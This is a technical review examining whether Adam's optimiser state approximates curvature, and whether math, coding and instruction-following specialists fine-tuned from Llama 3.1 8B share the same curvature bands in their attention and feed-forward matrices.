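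With a β of 0.999, v has a memory of about 1,000 steps, the time a squared gradient's weight takes to fall to 37% of its starting value. Li and colleagues put the memory at about 10,000 steps, but their definition, the time v takes to cover 63% of a change, gives 1,000.

Only the mathematics run was much longer than this memory. For the precise instruction specialist, v is close to a plain average over the whole run, including the first steps, when the model's weights were still almost those of the base model. It therefore reflects curvature along the path from the base model at least as much as curvature at the finished specialist.

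The values in the fourth column affect comparisons between specialists. Adam starts v at zero, so in a short run the weights it gives to the squared gradients add up to much less than 100%. Adam corrects for this when it takes a step, but the stored v is normally uncorrected, and Mahdavinia and colleagues' formula has no correction. If they compared uncorrected values, the mathematics specialist's would be about 4.4 times those of the precise instruction specialist even if both had identical gradients. The factor is the same for every model weight, so it changes the ratio between two specialists' values but not the pattern within either.

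The task also affects the scale of v. The sum of v over all the weights is roughly the recent average of the squared gradient norm (the norm is the length of the whole gradient vector). Mahdavinia and colleagues found high gradient norms for the knowledge and coding runs and much lower ones for mathematics and precise instruction following.

It is unclear whether the specialists had reached a minimum. At a minimum, the average gradient over the data is zero, but the gradient norm of a single batch stays above zero because of noise. There are some reasons to doubt that the specialists had reached a minimum. Mahdavinia and colleagues doubled the learning rate for the precise instruction run to speed up convergence, but the run had only 234 steps. In Altaf's runs with a much smaller model, a code specialist's weights were still moving away from the base after about 680 steps, although noise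 could explain part of this.

### Replacing a computed Fisher with Adam's record

To test how well the proxy works in practice, Li and colleagues took six published experiments that use a computed Fisher to decide how much each weight matters, and replaced the Fisher with v from the end of training. In each setting they also ran a baseline without any Fisher, such as plain averaging for merging or a random choice of weights for pruning.

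| Task | Computed Fisher | Adam's v | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging eight T5-Large language models (average accuracy, %) | 53.6 | 58.0 | 48.5 |
| Merging RoBERTa text classifiers with a second method (average accuracy, %) | 93.99 | 94.00 | 93.88 |
| Removing 75% of an image classifier's weights (accuracy, %) | 64.8 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Keeping only selected fine-tuned weights in BERT-Large (average score) | 82.4 | 82.3 | 73.2 |
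| Predicting which dataset to train on first (mean reciprocal rank, 0 to 1) | 0.421 | 0.468 | 0.136 |
| Learning ten image tasks in sequence (accuracy, %) | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

Adam's v did about as well as the computed Fisher in most settings and beat the baseline in all six. Computing the Fishers for the T5 merge took about eight hours, while loading v took less than a tenth of a second.

These experiments use the empirical Fisher, so they support using v to approximate it, but they don't test whether either matches the Hessian.

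The pruning and weight-selection tests use only the order of the weights, so they show that v ranks weights well within one model. The sequential-learning test also depends on the size of v's values. It used elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, and v worked there only after rescaling. Without rescaling, accuracy was 61.53%, no better than with no penalty. Comparing v between two specialists at the same weight also depends on scale.

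Li and colleagues also separated the effect of squaring batch averages from that of Adam's long memory. When they squared summed gradients at the end of training, with no running average, accuracy in the sequential-learning test was 75.38%. Reducing β to 0.95, which gives a memory of about 20 steps, lowered accuracy to 72.80%. A long memory therefore helps, even though it includes gradients computed at outdated weights.

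van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several ways to compute the Fisher for the same method, all at the end of training. On five image tasks learned in sequence, the exact Fisher gave 84.91% accuracy. The empirical Fisher gave 83.28%, and squaring the gradients of batches of 128 gave 83.38%. With no penalty, accuracy was 69.53%. Replacing the true Fisher with the empirical one cost about 1.6 points, while using batches cost nothing measurable. But on an easier set of tasks, the batch version needed a penalty setting orders of magnitude larger than the exact one did, so its values were again on a different scale.

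The T5 merge, the closest of these tests to what Mahdavinia and colleagues did, was also the least stable. On one of its eight datasets, merging with the computed Fisher scored 12.6%, merging with v 36.1%, and plain averaging 45.1%. The ranking also depended on when training stopped. When Li and colleagues merged each model at its best checkpoint instead of its last, the computed Fisher averaged 59.0% and v only 55.1%. Their explanation is that v needs enough training steps to settle. If so, the precise instruction specialist's record would be the least reliable of the five. But a shorter run does not always make v worse. In the pruning test, stopping after 10 epochs instead of 15 slightly raised the score for v, from 63.9% to 64.3%.

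## Do math, code and instruction specialists show the same curvature?

Mahdavinia and colleagues' mathematics and code specialists have their highest curvature estimates in the same rows and columns of the attention matrices. In one matrix, the two specialists' estimates differ by less than a factor of five at almost every weight checked. The evidence is mostly heatmaps with a few approximate numbers, all from one base model and one collection of training data.

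### One data collection, five specialists

Mahdavinia and colleagues took their data from the fine-tuning mixture of *TÜLU 3* (2024), an open project by the Allen Institute for AI that turns base models into assistants. They grouped most of the mixture's sources by the ability each teaches and trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each group.

| Specialist | Examples | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | Persona MATH, OpenMathInstruct 2, NuminaMath-TIR |
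| Coding | 142,275 | Persona Python, Evol CodeAlpaca |
| General instruction following | 116,871 | Conversations from WildChat, OpenAssistant and No Robots |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | FLAN v2 (many language tasks), SciRIFF (scientific text), TableGPT (tables) |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | Persona IF |

The five runs were otherwise nearly identical. Each trained all the weights for one epoch with AdamW, a common version of Adam. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶, except for the precise instruction specialist, where it was 1 × 10⁻⁵.

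The training sets also all use the same chat format, with the same markers for the system, user and assistant turns. The mathematics, coding and precise instruction sets all contain synthetic data from Tülu 3's "Persona" series, and the precise instruction set contains only this data. Any similarity between these specialists could therefore come partly from the format and style of their data.

The published sources list different learning-rate schedules. The paper lists a linear schedule for all five specialists, but pmahdavi's settings file *Llama-3.1-8B-precise-if / training_config.yaml*, from what appears to be the first author's account, lists a cosine schedule. So does *Llama 3.1 8B coding* (2025), a summary of the code specialist by the hosting company Featherless. Both schedules lower the rate to about zero by the end, so the difference probably matters little for Adam's v. Featherless'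 page on the precise instruction specialist, *Llama 3.1 8B precise if* (2025), lists AdamW's default settings, so β was 0.999 in that run.

### How much the specialists differ in ability

A match in curvature would mean little if the five specialists were almost the same model. Mahdavinia and colleagues tested them on eight benchmarks, along with the Tülu 3 model trained on the whole mixture for comparison. The table gives the scores as percentages.

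| Benchmark | General | Knowledge | Mathematics | Precise instruction | Coding | Tülu 3 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 17.0 | 17.1 | 31.6 | 19.9 | 18.1 | 29.0 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 57.5 | 58.9 | 75.7 | 59.4 | 56.1 | 76.7 |
| HumanEval (Python tasks) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 78.8 | 86.6 |
| HumanEval+ (the same tasks, stricter tests) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.9 | 63.2 | 74.4 | 80.5 |
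| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 51.6 | 53.8 | 25.7 | 71.7 | 42.5 | 71.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 67.1 | 63.4 | 65.0 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 68.8 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 57.1 | 62.9 | 58.3 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| PopQA (factual questions) | 31.7 | 30.1 | 29.6 | 30.7 | 30.1 | 29.5 |

The mathematics and precise instruction specialists are each clearly better than the others at their own subject. The mathematics specialist is by far the worst at following checkable instructions, scoring 25.7% on IFEval, compared with 71.7% for the precise instruction specialist.

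The coding specialist's lead on HumanEval is smaller than the paper suggests. According to the paper, the specialists without code training scored near zero, but its table shows this only for the general and knowledge specialists. The mathematics and precise instruction specialists solved about 70% of the tasks, so most of this ability probably came from the base model. Training on conversations or factual tasks is unlikely to have erased all of it. The scores of exactly zero could instead mean that the two models wrote their answers in a format the test couldn't run.

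The knowledge specialist is the least distinctive. It leads on reading comprehension, but the general specialist beats it on PopQA, which tests factual recall. All five specialists score within about four points of each other on BBH and about two on PopQA, so the training changed some abilities a lot and others hardly at all.

The mathematics, coding and precise instruction specialists therefore make the most informative comparison. The paper's attention figure shows only the mathematics and coding specialists, and its feed-forward figure also shows the precise instruction specialist. Neither shows the general or knowledge specialists, so the printed evidence covers three of the five specialists.

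### Matching bands in the attention matrices

Mahdavinia and colleagues took the square root of v for each weight and plotted it as a heatmap on a logarithmic colour scale. They then compared the two specialists' heatmaps for the query, key, value and output matrices.

These heatmaps show clear vertical and horizontal bands. Each column holds all the weights that multiply one entry of the input vector, and each row holds all the weights that produce one entry of the output. If a whole column is bright, all the weights that multiply that input entry have high curvature estimates. The brightest columns are in nearly the same positions in both specialists, and so are the brightest rows.

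Mahdavinia and colleagues show the heatmaps for layer 11 as an example. They report the same patterns in every layer and every type of weight matrix, and refer readers to the project's GitHub repository for the rest. They don't give a number for how often the brightest rows or columns coincide, although they do give overlap figures for the weights they select before merging.

The printed heatmaps also show only one weight in 256, because they sample evenly spaced rows and columns to reduce a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to 256 × 256. This is enough to show whether the bands line up in general, but it can miss a narrow band.

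The max-min ratio compares the models more directly. At each weight, it is the largest curvature estimate among the models divided by the smallest, so a ratio of 1 means the estimates are identical. If a weight's estimate is 2 in the mathematics specialist and 6 in the coding specialist, its ratio is 3. In the value matrix of layer 11, the estimates within each specialist span a factor of about 10,000, but the ratio between the two specialists is below 5 for almost all weights.

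This ratio reflects differences in both pattern and overall scale. The coding run's larger gradients raise its v everywhere, but if the team used uncorrected values, its shorter length would lower its v by a factor of about 1.4 relative to the mathematics specialist's. These effects would partly cancel, but nobody has published how much of the ratio they explain.

The ratio of the maximum to the minimum also tends to grow with the number of models, because adding a model can widen the range but not narrow it. If the specialists' estimates vary independently around a common value on a logarithmic scale, a typical two-fold ratio between two models becomes roughly four-fold among five. The ratio of 5 for two specialists therefore doesn't describe all five.

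### Is the ratio for v or its square root?

The paper doesn't specify whether the 10,000 and the 5 refer to v or its square root. The square root seems more likely because the ratio appears in the same figure as the heatmaps, which show the square root. However, the text describes it as a ratio of "diagonal curvatures", which would mean v itself.

If the numbers refer to the square root of v, v itself spans a factor of about 100 million within the matrix and differs by up to 25-fold between the specialists. Squaring doubles both numbers on a logarithmic scale, which doesn't change how similar the patterns are, but a merge would weight the two models more unequally. A weighted average takes 83% of a weight from one specialist and 17% from the other at a 5-to-1 ratio, and 96% and 4% at 25-to-1.

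### Why matching bands can hide real differences

The paper supports its claim of similar curvature by comparing the five-fold differences between specialists with the 10,000-fold range within each matrix. On a logarithmic colour scale covering that range, a five-fold difference spans only about a sixth of the scale. Two heatmaps with the same bands will therefore look alike even if the estimates at individual weights differ considerably.

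Suppose three weights have curvatures of 1, 100 and 10,000 in the mathematics specialist, and 4, 25 and 40,000 in the coding specialist. Both heatmaps would show a dark, a medium and a bright entry, in that order. But a merge that averaged the two models' weights in proportion to curvature would take 80% of the first and third weights from the coding specialist and 80% of the second from the mathematics specialist.

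The 10,000-fold range is also a poor baseline because it depends only on the two most extreme estimates in the matrix. Most of the estimates could be much closer together. If their logarithms follow a bell curve and a 10,000-fold range is typical for a sample of 65,536 weights, then roughly two thirds of the estimates lie within a factor of three of the middle value.

Two matrices with this spread and unrelated patterns would still have a ratio below 5 at about 70% of their weights. If the range covers the full value matrix of about 4.2 million weights, the share rises to about 80%. Most weights would therefore pass the test by chance, and the result is informative only because "almost all" of them passed, which is more than the 70–80% expected by chance.

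If "almost all" means 99%, the same assumptions imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the logarithms of the two specialists' estimates, or closer to 0.9 if it means 99.9%. A correlation of 0.8 is strong, but it would still leave about a third of the variation in one specialist unexplained by the other. These figures depend on the bell-curve assumption, but they suggest that the match is real and that the comparison with 10,000 exaggerates it.

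The paper doesn't include a baseline for unrelated patterns. A simple one would be to shuffle the rows and columns of one specialist's matrix and recompute the ratio. Shuffling would preserve the matrix's range of values and its bands but move the bands to different places.

A separate measurement supports the presence of bands within each specialist. If every estimate were a row factor times a column factor, the matrix would have a stable rank of 1. Mahdavinia and colleagues computed the stable rank of v for the mathematics and coding specialists and found values below 1.3 in every layer. A low stable rank is easier to reach for v than for an update, because all the entries of v are positive. But a positive matrix with no bands has a stable rank of about 1 plus the squared ratio of its entries' standard deviation to their mean. With the bell-curve spread above, that would be between 2 and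 3, so a value below 1.3 is good evidence of bands.

But stable rank doesn't measure where the bands are. Two specialists could both have a stable rank of 1.1 but have bright columns in different places. The evidence that the positions match comes from the heatmaps and the max-min ratio.

Li and colleagues found v's ranking of weights more reliable than its scale, so the finding that the same rows and columns stand out is better supported than any particular value of the ratio.

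### Two code specialists with different schedules

The differences between the mathematics and coding specialists could come from the training procedure instead of the subject. To check this, Mahdavinia and colleagues trained two code specialists on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. One used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate gradually. The other used WSD, which probably stands for "warmup-stable-decay" and keeps the rate constant for much of the run before lowering it.

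The layer 11 attention heatmaps of the two code specialists are virtually indistinguishable, and their max-min ratio is close to 1 throughout. The paper describes this ratio as an order of magnitude smaller than the one between the code and mathematics specialists. This can only refer to the excess over 1, because a max-min ratio can't fall below 1 and the code–mathematics ratio is mostly below 5. For example, ratios of 1.2 and 3 exceed 1 by 0.2 and 2.

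The result is consistent with chance alone. A code run has about 1,100 steps, so v averages roughly 1,000 squared gradients per weight. If those gradients follow a bell curve around zero, random variation changes v by about 4% to 5%, and two separate runs would typically differ by about 6%. Rare, very large gradients would increase the variation. The two runs may also have seen the same batches in the same order, because the published settings for the precise instruction specialist don't set a random seed and the training software then uses a fixed default.

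The control therefore shows that v is reproducible and that the schedule has little effect on it. This supports the paper's conclusion that the larger differences between the code and mathematics specialists come from the data. Some of those differences could come from the amount of data, because the code run was less than half as long as the mathematics run, so its v gives more weight to early training.

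A stricter control would train two code specialists on different halves of the code data. Their ratio would include the differences between two samples of the same subject, which the existing control leaves out. If that ratio were well above 1, some of the code–mathematics difference would come from the particular examples rather than the subject.

The control also varied only one part of the training recipe. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* reports that several components of the optimiser affect merging through a single quantity, the effective noise scale. In standard accounts of training, this kind of noise grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. The five-specialist study used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, except that it doubled the learning rate for the precise instruction specialist. It therefore can't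 show whether the bands would still match between specialists trained with very different amounts of noise.

The control also can't explain why the code and mathematics specialists are so similar, because it compares two runs that should match. Testing the similarity requires a pair that might not match, such as two models with the same design but different pretraining.

### Other bases and other measurements

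The evidence that the specialists' curvature matches comes from one study of one base model. A brief search found no study that repeats the comparison with another base model, with specialists trained by reinforcement learning, or with a directly computed Fisher or Hessian. Some related work has computed the Fisher directly, but for other purposes.

The closest result comes from *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026), which compares the Fisher information of different tasks in RoBERTa, a much smaller model used mostly to classify text. The tasks are BookCorpus, a collection of books from RoBERTa's pretraining data, and the tasks in GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding.

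The comparison uses an overlap score from earlier work on learning tasks in sequence. Each task has one Fisher value per weight, scaled so that the task's values sum to 1. The score is the sum, over all weights, of the square root of the product of the two tasks' values. It is 1 if the two tasks' Fisher values are proportional, and 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights.

This score also needs a baseline, because it can be well above zero even when two tasks depend mainly on different weights. In a model with two weights, if one task has Fisher shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other has 0.1 and 0.9, the score is still √0.09 + √0.09 = 0.6.

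To locate the overlap, the researchers split the pretrained weight matrices into groups of components by singular value. For every GLUE task, the overlap with BookCorpus was highest in the components with the largest singular values and fell steadily as the singular values decreased.

This evidence fits the idea that a base model's main structure remains important for later tasks, and it comes from a computed Fisher instead of Adam's v. It also suggests that the sharing is uneven, with less overlap in the finer details of the weights. However, it compares each task with pretraining text, not with other specialists, so it doesn't directly test the claim about specialists.

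*Where to Adapt Matters* (2026) computes the empirical Fisher for each weight of a language model to find out which layers are most sensitive. It describes the Fisher information in terms of the model's outputs. For a small change d to the weights, the shift in the model's probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is approximately

½ · dᵀ F d,

where F is the true Fisher matrix. This holds whether or not training has reached a minimum, so a true Fisher computed for each finished specialist would avoid one of the main doubts about v. The paper itself uses the empirical Fisher and compares layers, not specialists.

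Specialists trained with reinforcement learning would need a different approach because their Adam v is computed from gradients of a reward objective instead of the loss on example answers. If we compared the v of a reinforcement-learning specialist with that of a supervised one, we couldn't tell whether a difference came from the subject or the training method.

For each prompt, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* adds up its Fisher estimates over all the weights and compares the total with how much the reward varies between answers. The two were positively related when measured at the same checkpoint, but not when measured at different ones. This suggests that the sensitivity linked to each prompt changes during training, so a record averaged over many steps could be a poor guide to the finished model. But a total per prompt doesn't show whether the same rows and columns stay sensitive.

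The public release of the precise instruction specialist leaves out its optimiser states, so outsiders can't recompute its v without repeating the training. They can still compute a Fisher directly from the public weights and some data.

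## Does the pattern hold in the feed-forward layers?

The bands that Mahdavinia and colleagues found in the attention matrices also appear in the feed-forward matrices, and again line up between specialists. Most of a block's weights are in its feed-forward matrices, so this result covers more of the model than the attention result. But the evidence is thinner, because the paper shows feed-forward heatmaps for only one layer and gives no numerical max-min ratio for them.

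### What a row and a column stand for

For a token vector x, the feed-forward layer of a Llama model computes

output = W_down · (SiLU(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero. In Llama 3.1 8B, x has 4,096 entries and the two expanded vectors have 14,336. Each of these 14,336 positions is called a neuron.

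*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a neuron by three lists of weights. The gate and up weights determine what the neuron responds to, and the down weights determine what it adds to the token's vector. Suppose a neuron's up weights give 3 for some token. If its gate weights give 4, SiLU returns 3.93, and the neuron multiplies this by 3 and adds 11.8 times its down weights. If the gate weights give −4, SiLU returns −0.07 and the neuron adds almost nothing.

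| Matrix | Rows × columns | One row | One column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | One neuron's gate weights | All neurons' gate weights for one entry of the token vector |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | One neuron's up weights | All neurons' up weights for one entry of the token vector |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | All neurons' weights for one entry of the output | One neuron's down weights |

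The table follows the layout of Mahdavinia and colleagues' heatmaps. Some papers, including *Prox* (2026), swap the rows and columns.

A bright row in the gate or up heatmap marks a neuron with high curvature estimates, and a bright column marks an entry of the token vector. In the down heatmap, the columns are the neurons. If a neuron's gate stays shut on all of a specialist's data, small changes to its weights barely affect the loss, so its gate row, up row and down column should all be dark. Checking whether bands line up across the three matrices would show whether they correspond to whole neurons, but the paper doesn't include this check.

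### Three specialists at layer 11

Mahdavinia and colleagues plot the square root of v for the three feed-forward matrices of layer 11 in the mathematics, coding and precise instruction specialists, and report similar structure in all three specialists. Below the heatmaps they plot the max-min ratio at each weight, where darker areas show closer agreement.

Including the precise instruction specialist makes this a harder test than the attention comparison, which covered only the mathematics and code specialists. It also makes the ratio harder to interpret, because adding a third specialist can raise a typical ratio from two-fold to almost three-fold.

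If the team plotted uncorrected values of v, the short precise instruction run would by itself roughly halve that specialist's plotted values relative to the mathematics specialist's. This would raise the ratio but not move the bands, so the match in the bands' positions is again more reliable than the size of the ratio.

The heatmaps may also cover too few neurons to show that the same individual neurons stand out in each specialist. If Mahdavinia and colleagues reduced the feed-forward matrices to 256 × 256, as they did the attention matrices, each heatmap shows 256 of the layer's 14,336 neurons and one weight in 896.

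The control compares the two code specialists, which were trained on the same data with different learning-rate schedules. Their feed-forward heatmaps at layer 11 are nearly identical, with a low max-min ratio. This shows that v is as reproducible in feed-forward matrices as in attention matrices, but the control doesn't include the precise instruction specialist, which had twice the learning rate and about a fifth as many steps as the coding run. Any difference between that specialist and the other two could come from its data, its learning rate or its shorter training. Training it again at the usual learning rate, or training a code specialist for only 234 steps, would help separate these causes.

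### What "model-wide" can mean

Mahdavinia and colleagues conclude from these heatmaps that "shared geometry is a model-wide phenomenon". The heatmaps support this only in the sense that the match between specialists appears in the feed-forward matrices as well as the attention matrices.

It is less certain whether the match holds at every depth. Mahdavinia and colleagues report the same patterns in all 32 layers but show curvature only for layer 11. That layer may be a favourable example, because it lies in the middle of the model, where they find the specialists' feed-forward changes most alike. The evidence would be stronger with a number for each of the 96 feed-forward matrices, such as the correlation between two specialists' average curvature per neuron, and the same number for shuffled neurons as a baseline.

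The study doesn't test whether all layers have the same structure, though the phrase could also suggest that. It compares layer 11 of one specialist with layer 11 of another, never with layer 25. Someone could compare the columns of the gate and up matrices across layers, because every block reads a token vector with the same 4,096 entries. Neurons are harder to compare, because neuron 500 in one layer has no particular relation to neuron 500 in the next.

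Research on the weights suggests that layers differ. Gerstner and Schütze measured the cosine between each neuron's up and down weights in 12 models, including Llama 3.1 8B. A neuron with a positive cosine tends to strengthen the direction it detects in the token's vector, and one with a negative cosine tends to weaken it. In all 12 models, the median cosine was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones. These results describe what neurons do rather than their curvature, but they make identical structure at every depth unlikely.

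An even stronger reading is that one feed-forward network could serve every layer. In *Merging Feed-Forward Sublayers for Compressed Transformers*, Verma, Murray and Duh (2025) tested something close to this in a language model, an image classifier and a translation model. They chose a run of neighbouring layers and matched neurons across them by how similarly the neurons responded to sample data. They then reordered the neurons, averaged the weights, and used the average in all the chosen layers. Finally, they trained the models further to recover lost performance.

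Replacing a third of the feed-forward layers in this way lowered the image classifier's accuracy by about 1 point and the translation model's BLEU, a measure of translation quality, by 2 points. Performance stayed high with half of them replaced. Some feed-forward layers are therefore redundant, but only after reordering and retraining. A match between specialists does not imply this redundancy, because two specialists could match perfectly even if every layer within each were completely different from the rest.

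He and Cao (2025), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, did find a regularity across layers, but in the weights. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with its instruct version and with a reasoning model made from it. Fine-tuning multiplied the main singular values of nearly all the attention and feed-forward matrices by about the same factor. The exception was the attention output matrix, whose factor was larger in the reasoning model.

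As a contrast, He and Cao compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Qwen2.5-1.5B and found no common factor. Altaf's measurements showed that those two models are very far apart. If the instruct and reasoning models moved much less, the contrast may reflect the size of the change as much as the kind of training.

### Where the specialists differ

Two specialists can have similar curvature and still differ in which weight changes matter most, because a change's importance also depends on its size. Mahdavinia and colleagues scored each change by multiplying the weight's v by the square of the change, then kept the top 40% in each specialist. If a weight has a v of 100 in two specialists but changed by 0.01 in one and 0.03 in the other, its scores are 0.01 and 0.09.

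The differences depend on the type of matrix and on depth:

| Matrices | Layers | Which specialist keeps more of its changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate, up and down | First two | Precise instruction and coding, clearly ahead of mathematics |
| Gate, up and down | Between these and layer 22 | No clear lead over mathematics |
| Gate, up and down | 23 to 31 | Precise instruction far ahead, then coding, then mathematics |
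| Query and key | All, most clearly the middle | Mathematics, often with twice the share of precise instruction |
| Value and output | Most layers | Mathematics slightly ahead of coding, then precise instruction |

Mahdavinia and colleagues suggest that mathematics requires the model to follow complicated patterns between tokens, which attention handles. Following precise instructions may depend more on the features that the feed-forward layers extract from each token. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

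The rankings are also relative. Every specialist keeps 40% of its weights, so one that keeps more in the late feed-forward layers must keep fewer elsewhere. The rankings therefore show where each specialist's important changes are concentrated, but not whether its changes in those layers are more important in absolute terms. The precise instruction specialist's large share in layers 23 to 31 could also come partly from its short run, because its v still includes gradients from the start of training.

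Two studies of other models partly support the link between instruction following and feed-forward layers. *Weight Patching* (2026), which looks for the weights responsible for a behaviour, found that a few feed-forward neurons controlled how the model responded to instructions. Attention heads in the middle layers mainly passed the signal on, and neurons in later layers turned it into words. This fits the precise instruction specialist's concentration in late feed-forward layers.

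*Represented but misread* (2026) examined fine-tuned models that had become worse at telling two categories of input apart. In OLMo 2, putting the base model's feed-forward blocks back into the first 16 layers restored almost all of the lost ability, while putting its attention blocks back restored only some.

In Apertus, another open model, restoring the feed-forward part of the first eight layers raised d′, a measure of how well a model separates two categories, by 0.18. Restoring attention raised it by 0.17, with an uncertainty range that included zero. Restoring both raised it by 0.59, more than the sum of the separate gains, so the changes to attention and feed-forward layers seem to work together. Counting where a skill's important changes fall is therefore a risky way to assign the skill to one kind of layer.

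### Do neurons keep their roles after fine-tuning?

Matching curvature bands would be easier to explain if fine-tuning left the function of most neurons unchanged. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, the base model of the five specialists. The test passes each neuron's up weights through the model's final layer, which converts a vector into token scores, and records the highest-scoring token. That token was the same in the base model and Meta's instruct version for 75.4% of the 458,752 neurons.

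One of the unchanged neurons, in layer 26, is labelled "dog". When Davies fixed this neuron's output at a high value in the instruct model and asked the model for its favourite animal, it always talked about dogs. For this neuron at least, the label describes its role. For many others, the top token may be only slightly ahead of the next, so a small change in weights could change the label without changing the neuron's role.

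This measurement compares a base model with one fine-tuned model, not two specialists with each other. If two specialists each changed the labels of 24.6% of their neurons, they would still agree on at least 50.8% of the labels, and on about 57% if the changes were unrelated. Lightly trained specialists probably change fewer labels than Meta's instruct model did, but no one seems to have measured this.

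Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, studied entropy neurons, which are in the last feed-forward layer and adjust how confident the model is without changing which token it prefers. They identified ten in each model by their large weights and small direct effect on token scores. The sets in Llama 3.1 8B and its fine-tuned versions, including the Tülu 3 model, overlapped heavily.

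They also located where the models retrieve facts, by replacing the internal vectors for a false statement with those for a true one and measuring how much the answer changed. The resulting maps for the base and Tülu 3 models correlated at 0.979 to 0.998. But the maps only distinguish layers and token positions, so they can't show whether the same neurons store the facts.

Neurons look less stable when researchers record which ones respond to a prompt. In *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 1,200 instructions of six types, including mathematics and code. For each instruction, they counted how often each neuron's gate was positive and kept the most active neurons. They then compared these sets before and after fine-tuning using Jaccard similarity, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

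The similarity was 0.51 to 0.62 for two Llama 2 models, 0.38 to 0.43 for Mistral 7B, and 0.44 to 0.59 for a mixture-of-experts model from the Qwen family. For sets of equal size, 0.62 means that about 77% of the neurons stay in the set, and 0.38 means that about 55% do. This overlap is far more than chance if the sets are small, but about a quarter to almost half of the most active neurons still differ.

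For Llama 2 7B, Zhang, Gao and colleagues plotted where the changes fell for one code instruction and one mathematics instruction. Most of the newly active neurons were in the early and late layers. The specialists' important feed-forward changes differ most at roughly the same depths, but the plots cover only two instructions on an older model.

A similar contrast appears in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), which compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The cosine similarity between the raw activation vectors stayed above 0.96. When a sparse autoencoder split these vectors into many separate features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557, with the largest drops in deeper layers. Activations that look nearly the same overall can therefore differ considerably in their details, as can two heatmaps with the same bands.

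Mahdavinia and colleagues have released their specialists' weights, so other researchers could test neuron roles directly. They could run the same prompts through the specialists, record the most active neurons in each layer, and check whether those neurons are also the bright rows in the gate and up heatmaps.

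## Where does the shared curvature pattern come from?

The matching bands in the specialists' heatmaps have three possible sources. The specialists inherited the base model's weights, and with them most of its activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They have the same architecture, so the same equations produce their gradients. They also went through similar fine-tuning, on chat data in a single format. Mahdavinia and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these sources. The first question is why a matrix of squared gradients has bands, and the second is why the bands fall in the same rows and columns in different specialists.

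### Why squared gradients form bands

A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector y = Wx. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the input xⱼ and adds the result to the output yᵢ. For one token, the chain rule gives the gradient of that weight as

gᵢⱼ = eᵢ · xⱼ,

where eᵢ is the output error, the rate at which the loss rises as yᵢ rises. The squared gradient is eᵢ² · xⱼ², which is a row factor times a column factor. A matrix of this form has rank one, because every row is a multiple of every other row.

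Adam's v averages squared gradients over many tokens. If the size of error i is unrelated to the size of input j from token to token, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

vᵢⱼ ≈ (average of eᵢ²) · (average of xⱼ²).

An input that is usually large therefore brightens its whole column, and an output with large errors brightens its whole row.

The formula is approximate for two reasons. First, Adam squares batch gradients, so v also contains products of different tokens' gradients. Second, errors and inputs can be correlated. Suppose half the tokens are digits and half are letters. On digits, input 1 and error 1 are 1 and the others are 0. On letters, input 2 and error 2 are 1 and the others are 0. The true average is 0.5 in the two diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, but the formula gives 0.25 everywhere. The true matrix has a stable rank of 2 and no bands.

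### How a wide range can go with small ratios

In a matrix with two rows and three columns, one specialist might have column factors (100, 1, 1) and row factors (1, 4), while the other has column factors (80, 1.2, 0.9) and row factors (1.5, 3).

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First specialist, output 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| First specialist, output 2 | 400 | 4 | 4 |
| Second specialist, output 1 | 120 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
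| Second specialist, output 2 | 240 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| Larger value ÷ smaller, output 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.35 |
| Larger value ÷ smaller, output 2 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 1.48 |

The values in the first specialist span a factor of 400, but the two specialists differ by less than a factor of 2 at any weight. The factor of 400 is the range of the column factors, 100, times the range of the row factors, 4. The ratio between the specialists at each weight is also a row ratio times a column ratio. The two specialists' row factors differ by at most a factor of 1.5 and their column factors by at most 1.25, so their values at any weight can differ by at most a factor of 1.875.

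This weakens the evidence from the max-min ratios in layer 11. The value matrix there has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If v were exactly a row factor times a column factor, 5,120 numbers would determine all of its values. The close agreement at almost all of the 4.2 million weights would then come from agreement between about 5,000 numbers in each specialist. That is one broad similarity, though still far more agreement than chance would produce.

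### How close the real matrices come to rank one

Mahdavinia and colleagues measured a stable rank below 1.3 in every layer, which means that the strongest direction of v holds at least 77% of the sum of squares. The stable rank may depend on the model and the statistic. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, puts it near 3 for similar optimiser records.

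Stable rank also depends almost entirely on the largest values. In the first specialist of the example, the values 100 and 400 account for 99.98% of the sum of squares, so rearranging the four small values would destroy the pattern among them but leave the stable rank at about 1.

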